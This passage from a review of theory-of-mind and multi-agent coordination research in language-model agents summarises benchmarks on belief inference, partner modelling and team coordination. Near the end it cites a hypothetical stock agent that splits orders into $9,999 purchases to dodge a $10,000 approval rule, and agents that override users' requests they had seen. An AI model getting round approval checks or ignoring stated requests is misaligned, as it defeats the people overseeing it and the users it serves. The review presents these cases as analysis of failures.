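| Model | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
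| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

The four models were about equally good at answering questions, but GPT-5 was far better at acting. It was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, although its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hotel and a hospital. GPT-5 also produced the right beliefs in 74 tasks where it had failed the questions. So a model's score on questions about beliefs can be a poor guide to whether it can plan to change them.

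This doesn't show that GPT-5 would win hidden games of MindGames. The characters go wherever the model sends them, so it doesn't have to account for what they want, and it has all the information that determines their beliefs. In that respect the task is closer to the revealed condition, in which o1-preview and o3 already outperformed people.

### Inferring beliefs and desires from where people walk

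Researchers can build the distinction between beliefs and desires into a system instead of relying on a language model to keep them consistent. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural network that learns from the routes of simulated pedestrians. The map has 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. On each trip, the pedestrian chooses a category, picks a place in it that he thinks is open, and takes a nearly direct route there.

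The network predicts his destination in three stages:

1. It estimates how much he likes each place from ten of his past trips.
2. It compares those trips with his five most recent ones to estimate which places he thinks are open. If he has stopped visiting a favourite café, he may think it has closed.
3. It predicts his destination from these two sets of estimates and the part of the current route that it has seen.

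His past trips can affect the prediction only through the estimates of his desires and beliefs. A researcher can therefore change one estimate while holding everything else fixed and see how the prediction changes.

Halfway through a trip, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time. An inverse-planning model with built-in knowledge of how the pedestrians move scored 35%. For pedestrians with combinations of false beliefs that had not occurred in training, the network scored 34% at the halfway point, against 28% for a similar network that learned to estimate beliefs and desires but did not have to base its predictions on them.

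The network evidently learned to use desires but made little use of beliefs. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for a single category, the probability of a destination in that category rose by about 34 percentage points on average. When they changed the belief estimates to mark his actual destination as closed, its probability fell by only 1.5 points, or 2.4 points for pedestrians who were not in the training data. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in the simulation sets out for a place he thinks is closed. Removing the belief estimates altogether also made almost no difference to the network's accuracy.

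The researchers also made the same change to the simulated pedestrian's actual mental state and let him choose again. His new destination matched the network's revised prediction in only 6% to 22% of cases, and matches were generally more common after changes to desires than to beliefs.

The method's main advantage over prompting a language model is control. A researcher can ask a language model where a man would go if he thought the café was closed, but the prompt provides no separate record of his beliefs to edit and no guarantee that the rest of the model's representation of him stays the same. However, a language model can be given any belief that someone can put into words, while this network covers only 24 places. Training the network also required the pedestrians' true beliefs and desires, which nobody has for real people. Doering and colleagues did not test a language model on the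 same task, so the study doesn't show which would predict better.

Other researchers combine the two approaches. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), a language model supplies the details of a situation and a separate probabilistic model draws the inferences. The probabilistic model uses the same assumptions to infer mental states from actions and to predict actions from mental states. This addresses the kind of inconsistency found in GPT-4o, although the language model may still get the details wrong. The full calculation is too slow when there are many possibilities, so *MindZero* (2026) instead trains a model that handles images and text to produce likely beliefs and goals directly, each with a probability. Without the full calculation, consistency is not guaranteed, so a model trained this way would still need a check like the one Muchovej and colleagues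 applied to GPT-4o.

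## Can agents act on what their partners know and believe?

Language-model agents can act on what a partner knows or is likely to do when the situation is simple. By late 2025, the best agents matched or beat people in some repeated games. Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what to tell a partner and when. Some tests exaggerate this weakness because researchers built them from tasks that models had already failed.

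### Predicting a partner and responding to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do or say what it believes or wants, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent. Story-based belief tests measure only the literal kind. Psychologists assume that a person who can predict a partner's next move will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this of a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the functional kind matters more for agents, because their job is rarely to describe behaviour from the outside.

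The simplest example is a game of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who makes the same move in all 100 rounds. A win earns one point, a loss costs one and a tie earns nothing. Against someone who always plays rock, a player should soon settle on paper. Riemer and colleagues measure how far a player falls short of this, which they call regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

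Here *T* is the number of rounds, *r*<sub>t</sub> is what the player earned in round *t*, and *r*\*<sub>t</sub> is what the best possible play against this partner would have earned in that round. Perfect play earns one point per round and random play earns zero on average, so random play has a regret of about one per round. The table shows the regrets converted back into points. The last column shows what each player would have earned by always choosing the move that beats the one it predicted its partner would make.

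| Player | Predicted the partner's move correctly | Points per round | Points if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 64% | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Llama 2, an open model from 2023, almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but still earned next to nothing. In early experiments, Riemer and colleagues found that such models chose the three moves about equally often. This is safe against a clever opponent, because it leaves no pattern to exploit, but it misses the chance to beat an opponent whose play never changes.

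The mistake may have little to do with theory of mind. When the researchers told a later model, Llama 3 70B, which move its partner was about to make, it still earned only about 0.76 points per round. The model no longer had to infer anything about its partner and only had to pick the move that would win. It did better (0.90) when the instructions stressed winning and left out the table of payoffs, so it probably had trouble following the long prompt.

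The last row shows the opposite pattern. The distilled DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, played almost perfectly but was much worse at predicting its partner's moves. It also struggled with partners that responded tit-for-tat to its own moves. Against them, it fell 0.91 points per round short of the best play in rock-paper-scissors, compared with 0.22 for the learning program, although it beat that program in a coordination game.

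The learning program did well by finding out which moves scored well. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define functional theory of mind by what a player achieves, without requiring a model of the partner's mind. A high score in a repeated game is therefore weak evidence that a player has inferred what its partner believes. *DialToM* (2026) uses "functional" more loosely still, applying it to tests in which a model predicts a character's behaviour, which is literal theory of mind under the original definition.

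### Choosing the same word

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) designed a game called EAST, in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy takes the role of a person with a particular profession. The copies play only once, so they cannot learn from the results. They have to find what game theorists call a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without talking.

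Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The instructions tell the players that the best choice depends on what they know about each other.

When the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, both players should choose "stitches", because both professions use them. "Fabric" suits only the tailor and "scalpel" only the surgeon, so neither player could be sure which the other would prefer.

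In the one-sided version, the tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor except that the tailor knows this. The surgeon has no reason to look for a link with tailoring, so both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon can get this right by picking the most surgical word, without considering the partner. The tailor's task is harder because it requires ignoring the word that suits a tailor and the word that suits both professions.

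When neither agent knows the other's profession, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either job and is the only word on the list with no connection to the others.

The researchers tested 14 models on ten such lists, with three versions of the instructions. These asked the model to answer straight away, to think step by step, or to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, made the expected match in nearly every game with mutual or one-sided knowledge. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half of the games with mutual knowledge and only 20 to 30% of the one-sided games. A pair would score 25% in the one-sided games if the surgeon always chose "scalpel" and the tailor chose at random, so these scores are little evidence that the tailors allowed for what the surgeon didn't know.

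In the version without any shared knowledge, almost all models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled, unless they were instructed to consider what the other player knew. With that instruction, most models reached the expected word in 10 to 30% of games.

The models' written reasoning helps explain the failures. One model playing the tailor in a one-sided game wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although the instructions had just ruled this out, and chose "fabric". When neither player knew the other's profession, models most often went wrong by choosing the word that suited their own job and assuming the partner would see its appeal. In many other games, the models correctly described what both players knew but still failed to coordinate, as Llama 2 did in rock-paper-scissors.

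The result for the one-sided games is more convincing than the one for the games without shared knowledge. A tailor who reads "scalpel" and "stitches" could guess that the partner is a surgeon, and a surgeon who reads "fabric" could guess that the partner is a tailor. If both then chose "stitches", they would win under the game's instructions, but Rocca and colleagues would count the match as accidental. Nobody has tested what people would do.

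The lists also need checking. Two of the ten are nearly the same, since both pair a tailor with a surgeon. Another expects a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher to settle on "school", which works only if they think of both fish and classrooms. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the lists and also judged the reasoning of all the models, including its own. This may have given it an advantage, because it had come up with the links between the words. Every model played with a copy of itself, so the scores don't show how well a model would coordinate with a different model or a person.

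### Household tasks with private information

Unlike the players in EAST, agents at work can usually send messages. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents use messages in 300 tasks set in a simulated house. In each task, two or more agents have to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent has some private information, may enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages.

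In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet in the kitchen. The first agent knows that the right one is cabinet 43, but it isn't allowed to enter the kitchen. The second knows that the frame is in a closet it isn't allowed to enter. The third can fetch the frame but doesn't know where it belongs. Each agent can send one message, so the first should start by telling a partner which cabinet to use.

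Instead, the first agent spent the opening 15 turns on other jobs. By the fifth turn, the second agent had guessed cabinet 40 and told the third to take the frame there. When the first agent named cabinet 43, the frame was already in the wrong place and the game was almost over. The first agent had the one fact the task depended on, but did not act as though the others lacked it.

The researchers counted a task as complete if the team of agents left the objects and furniture as the goal required. They also scored each agent's answers to questions, asked at the end, about what its partners knew, such as whether a partner thought the fridge was open. The table gives the average for single attempts on the standard and hard halves of the benchmark.

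| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
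| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Each model attempted each task three times. On the hard half, the models completed the task in 5% of single attempts and averaged 45% on the belief questions, also over single attempts. Juneja and colleagues emphasise how often a model succeeded on all three attempts, which was 0% for every model on the hard half. This adds little to the 5%, because a model that succeeds on only one attempt in twenty will almost never succeed three times running. Nor is the 0% a fair comparison with the 45%, which would fall to about 16% if the belief questions also had to be right three times out of three.

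The researchers' choice of tasks also lowered the completion scores. A language-model agent wrote new tasks after looking at earlier ones as examples. For the hard half, 90% of the examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard half. An appendix describes a further filter, which normally kept a new task only if the checking model failed it when agents had private information but completed it when they all knew everyone's secrets.

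This gives researchers a useful set of difficult cases for testing whether later models improve. But the set can't be used to estimate how often agents fail at ordinary household tasks, because the researchers selected tasks that agents failed. They didn't also select for wrong answers to the belief questions, so the selection lowered the score for acting but not the score for knowing, which makes the gap between the two look larger.

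On the standard half there was no gap on average, and the two Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the questions correctly. The selection doesn't fully explain the results, because both Gemini models did far worse on the hard half even though no Gemini model was among those whose failures guided the writing of new tasks. The hard tasks must be difficult for reasons that apply to several models.

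It was sensible to check that agents could complete each task with all secrets shared. Without this check, 51% of the tasks would have been impossible even for agents who knew everything. The check also rules out the explanation that agents failed because they couldn't find or move the objects. But sharing the secrets removes the need to plan messages, so an agent might pass the check and then fail the task because it managed a small message budget badly, even if it knew what information its partners lacked.

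Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with tracking or sharing knowledge. In seven, an agent withheld a crucial fact until too late, as with the picture frame. In four, an agent wasted scarce messages, for example by writing to a partner it couldn't reach. In eight, an agent did its job but never told the partner who needed to know. This last problem can't by itself have caused the failures, because the completion score depends only on the final state of the environment, so an action counts even if the agent tells nobody about it.

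Better evidence comes from a change to the agents' private information. Normally, this information could not tell them how to coordinate, such as whom to ask for help. When the researchers relaxed this rule, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Working out what to tell whom was evidently part of the difficulty, but more than half of the attempts still failed.

### Games in which GPT-5 keeps up with people

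Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, found much stronger performance in two competitive games. They compared model data collected between August and October 2025 with the choices of 251 people.

In the first, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by shirking when the employer doesn't inspect and working when it does. The employer was a computer program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would affect what the employee expected, so an employee who followed an obvious pattern would do badly.

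On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned 0.55 on average and GPT-5 earned 0.53, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 earned 0.37 because it chose to work in only 5% of rounds. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, it earned 0.56.

This improvement resembles what Riemer and colleagues wanted to see, a prediction about the partner leading to a better action. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned over 50% more when it made predictions first, even though its predictions were right less than half the time. It may have earned more mainly because it varied its choices, which made it harder for the employer to exploit.

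The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs. The simplest didn't reason about the player's thinking, the next predicted the player's moves, and the most advanced also took into account what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. A DeepSeek model did worse than people overall and got much worse against the more advanced programs.

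To find out how the players adapted, Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of strategic reasoning to their choices. They estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one step further than whichever program it faced, while people did this reliably only against the simplest program. These estimates are based only on the players' moves, so they describe a strategy that would produce similar choices but can't confirm that GPT-5 represented its opponent's beliefs. Players who adapted correctly more often didn't earn significantly more.

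GPT-5 had some advantages over people in rock-paper-scissors. On every turn, its prompt listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember. People had three seconds to choose a move, while GPT-5 had no time limit. Each person also played all three opponents in succession, whereas each run of GPT-5 played only one. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list of past rounds would have made the comparison fairer.

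Even so, GPT-5 could clearly exploit a predictable partner, unlike Llama 2. Its success is compatible with the poor results of newer models in the simulated house. A rock-paper-scissors player can see the opponent's past moves, has only three options and doesn't need to inform anyone. An agent in the house has to notice that a partner lacks a fact, decide that this matters more than its current job, and find someone who can receive the message. Similarly, in the persuasion game MindGames, o1-preview did well when it could see what its target knew and badly when it had to ask.

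### How often real systems fail this way

These tests are all artificial, and the failures they expose might be rare in practice. Some evidence of how common they are comes from MAST-Data, a public collection of 1,642 records of language-model agents working together in seven software systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled each record with the kinds of failure that occurred. One group of labels, "inter-agent misalignment", covers cases in which agents fail to work together properly.

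Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, asked how many of the misalignment cases are failures to consider a partner's state of mind. For a case to count, the partner had to have an identifiable role, belief, intention or state of knowledge, and another agent had to act without properly considering it. The record also had to show what the agent should have done, and the case had to allow a clear question and answer.

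Only 39 of the 242 records they examined (16%) met all these conditions. They had already excluded another 258 records of agents solving mathematics problems, because the "partner" in those was usually a program that ran code. Including those records lowers the share to about 8%.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate for multi-agent systems in general. The strict conditions exclude cases in which an agent probably misjudged its partner but the record is too unclear to prove it. Of the 39 clear cases, 28 came from GPT-4o running in MetaGPT, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. In the same system, CodeLlama produced none in 86 records. Ishfaq and Melo warn against concluding that CodeLlama understands its partners better, because many of its records consisted of repeated prompts and loops of questions and answers, in which nobody could isolate a mistake about a partner.

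The clear cases also vary in how much they involve theory of mind. In one, a supervisor agent used account passwords, failing to consider that the agent handling Spotify needed an access token. In another, a coder agent put a time such as 09:30 into a field that accepts only the hour, and a tester agent tested the schedule without checking the format. The coder had a false belief about the field, but a good tester would have checked the format without thinking about the coder's beliefs.

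Other breakdowns of failures also suggest that "misalignment" includes many problems besides misunderstanding a partner. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) classifies 32.3% of failures as misalignment. The largest type, an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, accounts for 13.2%. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8%, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9% and withholding information for 0.8%. Withholding information was one of the main problems in the simulated house, where the researchers had designed the tasks to require sharing it.

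A single failure can also have several causes, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label for each. In one of Ishfaq and Melo's ambiguous cases, a programmer agent built a graphical program although its partner had asked for a text-based one. The system's settings specified a graphical design, so the programmer may have understood its partner but followed the settings instead.

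### Why these tests seldom reveal mistakes about desires

In most of these tests, the researchers tell the agents what everyone is trying to achieve. Both players in the word game want to match, and the agents in the house share a task. An agent can therefore misjudge what its partner knows, but it has little opportunity to misjudge what its partner wants. If a partner carries the picture frame towards the wrong cabinet, the agent can tell from the shared goal that this is a mistake. Without a shared goal, the partner might want the frame there.

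Competition doesn't change this much if the rules settle what each side wants. The opponent in rock-paper-scissors wants to win, and the player only has to work out how it will try. Similarly, in *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026), one agent knows where a reward is and is told whether to help or mislead its partner. The small image-and-text models tested rarely managed either. Several barely moved or kept choosing the same box, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models understood their partners.

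The household benchmark comes closest to testing desires, because half of its tasks give agents private goals as well as a shared one. In some of the examples, the two directly conflict, although Juneja and colleagues say that they don't. In one, the shared goal requires the fridge to be open at the end, while one agent's private goal requires it to be closed. These desires are incompatible, like Susi's and Tom's plans for their boat. The agent with the private goal said it would close the fridge, and then did.

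A partner who had understood that desire could have planned to reopen the fridge, but the benchmark does not separately measure whether anyone understood it. The completion score counts only the final state of the house, and the questions at the end are about what partners know, not what they want.

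## Do agents infer what their partners want, and does it help them coordinate?

Language-model agents can infer a partner's immediate goal from its actions when both can see the same situation. Acting on that inference helps in some tasks and adds little in others, and asking a model to predict its partner's next move can make the pair do worse. When agents serve different people, those people usually state their wishes. When these agents fail, it is mostly because they miss messages, set no priorities or don't follow through.

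### What is hidden

Coordination problems differ in what one agent doesn't know about the other.

| What is hidden | Example | What the agent has to attribute |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's goal | Two cooks can see the whole kitchen. One walks off, and the other has to work out whether she means to wash plates or chop mushrooms. | A desire |
| The partner's information | Two agents have to put a picture frame on the right cabinet, and only one knows which cabinet that is. | Knowledge, ignorance or a false belief |
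| Both | Anna's assistant turns down a restaurant. Anna may dislike the food, or the assistant may wrongly think that the place is closed. | A desire and a belief together |
| Neither | Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and they will crash if they swerve to the same side. | An expectation about what the other will do |

When only its partner's goal is hidden, an agent can take the shortcut from the cookie-jar argument and use its own knowledge of the facts in place of its partner's. This fails if the partner's knowledge is hidden too, and the agent may then have to ask, which o1-preview seldom did in the persuasion game.

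Agents can also fail to coordinate when they have the same information and could know each other's jobs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary retailer with one agent that orders stock and another that sets prices. Both receive a forecast that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300%. The ordering agent buys huge numbers, assuming that prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. Neither agent used the forecast and the other's job to predict what the other would do.

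Thinking harder about the other agents is sometimes not enough to coordinate with them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that each had to choose a service. Eight of their requests could succeed, but in all five models tested, groups that shared a record of past successes left some of this capacity unused. Giving each agent a different number reduced the loss. In two of the models, groups did much worse when all nine agents shared one of these numbers. Identical agents with identical evidence tend to make the same choice, and even an arbitrary difference between them can lead them to choose differently.

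### Guessing a partner's current job

An agent may infer that its partner has started washing plates and still keep heading to the sink to do the same. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built an agent to avoid this mistake. It plays a burrito-making version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A language model picks one of 27 jobs, such as fetching rice or chopping, and ordinary software carries it out in small steps. The agent sees its partner's actions but not which job the partner has chosen.

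The agent infers the job by inverse planning:

$$P(j \mid a_1,\dots,a_n) \propto P(j)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(a_i \mid j)$$

Here *j* is a job and *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub> are the partner's latest actions, up to ten of them. P(*j*) depends on how often the partner seems to have done that job before. To estimate P(*a*<sub>i</sub> | *j*), the agent assumes that its partner would carry out a job the way it would itself. It then uses the estimate to decide when to change its own plan:

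1. Before updating its estimate, the agent calculates how probable the partner's latest actions would be if its current best guess were right.
2. If the result is below 4%, the agent treats the guess as contradicted.
3. It drops its own job, provided that the guess had been stable and at least 65% probable and that it had not just replanned.
4. It updates the estimate, and the language model chooses a new job.

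Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its partner is washing plates and a 10% chance that it is chopping. The partner turns to the chopping board, which a plate-washer would do 2% of the time and a chopper 50% of the time. Counting only this action, 2% is below the threshold, so the agent stops to replan. It now puts the probability of chopping at (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02), or 74%.

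Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, which also guesses its partner's intentions but finishes its current job before it plans again. The partners were twelve programs trained to favour or avoid particular jobs. In the most open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's job about equally well (79% and 78%). But after identifying it correctly, ProAgent still chose or continued an unsuitable job of its own 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new agent. The new agent therefore had better functional theory of mind, although the two agents' literal theory of mind was about equally good.

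The researchers also tested the two uses of the estimate separately. With partners that had preferences about plates, the full agent scored 1,533 in the open kitchen. It scored 1,405 when the estimate only triggered replanning, 1,190 when the estimate only appeared in the language model's prompt, and 1,080 with neither. Scores varied widely between runs, but the order was the same for two of the three groups of partners in that kitchen.

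The method's clearest advantage over simpler rules is that it replans less often. An agent that replanned every ten steps scored almost as well with the same partners (1,490), but it replanned 43 times per game, while the new agent replanned twice. With partners that had preferences about cooking, the ten-step agent scored 515 and the new agent scored 337. ProAgent also beat the new agent with these partners when both used GPT-4o (388), although Goel and colleagues write that their agent beats ProAgent in every layout. In a kitchen where the cooks depend heavily on each other, all the language-model agents scored close to zero. Agents trained specifically on the game did better in most settings.

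### Building from two private pictures

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested goal inference with people. A person and a robot took turns adding coloured pieces to a small structure. Each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from one side, and the structure had to match both pictures. Both could see the pieces and every move, so only the goals were hidden.

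The robot considered four pictures that the person might have and initially gave each a probability of 25%. After every two steps, a language model listed the moves that someone with each picture might make. The model compared these lists with the person's actual moves, and the robot raised the probability of the pictures that fitted best. The robot used these probabilities to plan its next move, and a conventional program rejected any physically impossible move, such as placing a piece in mid-air.

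Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They filled in a questionnaire about their trust in robots before the experiment and again after each version. Their average score beforehand was 68.6.

| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
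| Trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Comparing the top two rows tests goal inference, but with five participants, a difference of 1.2 steps could easily be due to chance. The probability of the correct picture rose after each update, but there were only two updates per game. The robot also had an easier problem than most assistants, because it had only four possible goals to choose from. Participants could also talk to the robot, so it may have learned some of their goals from what they said.

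An agent like the robot trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, can do very badly with an unfamiliar partner. In simulation, a pair of such agents finished every game in five steps, but one paired with a language-model planner never finished within the limit of 15. Pairs of language-model planners finished only six games out of ten, so the human participants probably did much of the coordinating in the main experiment.

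### Partners who reason to different depths

Two agents can know each other's goals and still fail to coordinate because they think about each other in the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this in a game with no hidden information. In each of 15 rounds, two agents choose A or B at the same time. Each gets five points if their choices differ and none if they match, so each can earn at most 75.

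The researchers made agents reason to a fixed depth. A level-0 agent doesn't predict its partner's choice, a level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0, and a level-2 agent assumes its partner is at level 1. The table shows what each does after both agents have chosen A.

| Level | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no prediction | Switches to B |
| 1 | Switch to B | Stays with A |
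| 2 | Stay with A | Switches to B |

When a level-0 agent plays a level-1 agent, one switches, the other stays, and they coordinate. Two level-0 agents both switch, and then both switch back. Two level-1 agents each wait for the other to move. A level-2 agent and a level-0 agent also fail to coordinate, because both switch. When agents remembered only the previous round, every pair one level apart scored 75 and every other pair scored zero, so more reasoning about a partner can be useless if it doesn't suit the partner's level.

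Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent works out its partner's level as it plays. It simulates three partners, one at each level, and records how often each correctly predicts the real partner's choice. One version always uses the simulated partner with the fewest errors, while the other picks one at random, with lower odds for those that have been wrong more often. Both versions earned between 70 and 75 points with partners at any fixed level.

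When the adaptive agents played copies of themselves, the version that always relies on the best predictor scored zero, because both copies adapted in the same way at the same time. The version with random choices scored 68. As with the groups of nine agents, the copies had to differ in some way to coordinate.

These failures should be rarer outside such strict games. In a version with three options, where any two different choices win, most mismatched pairs scored between 40 and 66, and one pair at matching levels scored only 46.5. The researchers also made the model's answers more random in that version, so it is unclear which change mattered more. In Overcooked, the adaptive agents took 48 or 49 steps to finish the task with a range of unfamiliar partners, about the same as a standard reinforcement learning agent (49).

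### Learning to represent a partner's reasoning

A description in words tends to commit a model to one guess about its partner. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, instead train a model to represent its partner as ten vectors, or lists of numbers, which could keep several possibilities open. During training, two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, play together. The researchers take ten vectors from one copy's internal activity as it reasons. The other copy can't see that reasoning, but it learns to produce ten similar vectors from what it can see. Training minimises

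$$L = 1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(\hat z_k,z_k)$$

where $z_k$ is a vector from the partner's reasoning, $\hat z_k$ is the model's attempt to match it, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The model gets no reward for playing well. In later games, it produces its ten vectors before it reasons about its own move.

The table shows average scores over three Overcooked kitchens.

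| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 |
| Told to think about its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 |
| Using Mu and colleagues' adaptive method | 98.9 |
| Trained to produce the vectors | 106.7 |
| Shown its partner's real intention and next action | 117.7 |

The last row shows how much accurate information about a partner raises the score in this game, and the vectors produced about half of that gain. They also helped when the partner was GPT-5.4, which the model had never been paired with in training. Simply telling the model to think about its partner added only 1.7 points on average and lowered the score in one kitchen.

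The researchers also stopped games to ask the model about its partner, with six possible answers to each question. Training raised its accuracy from 53% to 62% on which task the partner was pursuing, and from 42% to 52% on what the partner believed. The lower scores on beliefs don't show that desires are easier to infer, because the desire question was first-order and the belief question was second-order, asking what the partner thought *the model* was trying to do.

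### When predictions do harm

In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether predicting a partner helps. A simulated robot and a simulated human, each run by its own language model, shared household jobs such as carrying plates to the kitchen. They could not talk. On 1,000 tasks, the researchers separately switched three kinds of help on and off:

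- **Seeing the partner.** Each agent could see what the other was doing when they were in the same room. This reduced wasted effort for all four models tested.
- **Sharing facts about objects.** Agents in the same room automatically shared what they knew about where things were. This cut the time taken by up to 25% but barely changed how often they succeeded.
- **Predicting the partner.** Each agent had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. This lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons.

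Poor predictions are a likely reason. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the two Llama models predicted the wrong type of action more than half the time. The instructions for making predictions also lengthened the prompt, which may have distracted the models. Agents that had to predict mentioned their partners far more often, so mentioning a partner often doesn't indicate good coordination.

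This result is compatible with the gains Goel and colleagues found in their kitchen experiment. Their agent calculated its partner's job from the partner's actions and changed course only when those actions contradicted a confident guess. Szlatincsán and colleagues instead had a language model predict what would happen next at every decision, and it planned around those predictions, which were often wrong.

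### Agents that serve different people

People increasingly use their own agents to manage a calendar, budget or booking shared with other people's agents. The users' wishes can be incompatible, like Susi's and Tom's plans for their boat. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the paper's four settings.

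| Setting and score | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Programmers share a queue before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic (patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked) | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

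In the fourth setting, personal assistants made a group order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The coordinator has one advantage in this comparison because it receives every user's request directly, while agents in a team have to learn about other users' wishes from each other. But the team agents' failures mostly didn't come from having to infer unstated wishes, since in 94% to 99% of the completed team orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised them. That agent had received the message in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. When it had, it honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

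When the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that stopped agents from checking out with unread messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without it. Late messages were therefore a large part of the problem, but many agents still went against a request they had seen. In 65% to 77% of all team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that violated the request, such as removing the requested item.

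Agents in the other settings also seemed to have problems with priorities and follow-through. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With an added leader and instructions to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

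Paliskara and colleagues didn't test how well the agents understood what other users wanted, so misunderstandings may have contributed. But an agent can understand a conflicting wish and still not know whose should take priority. In another imaginary example from Reid and colleagues, one agent tries to keep plenty of stock and another tries to keep cash free. When the second demands approval for any order above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The agents understand each other well enough to obstruct each other, but they still need a shared priority or someone to decide between them.

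### Should agents learn about desires first?
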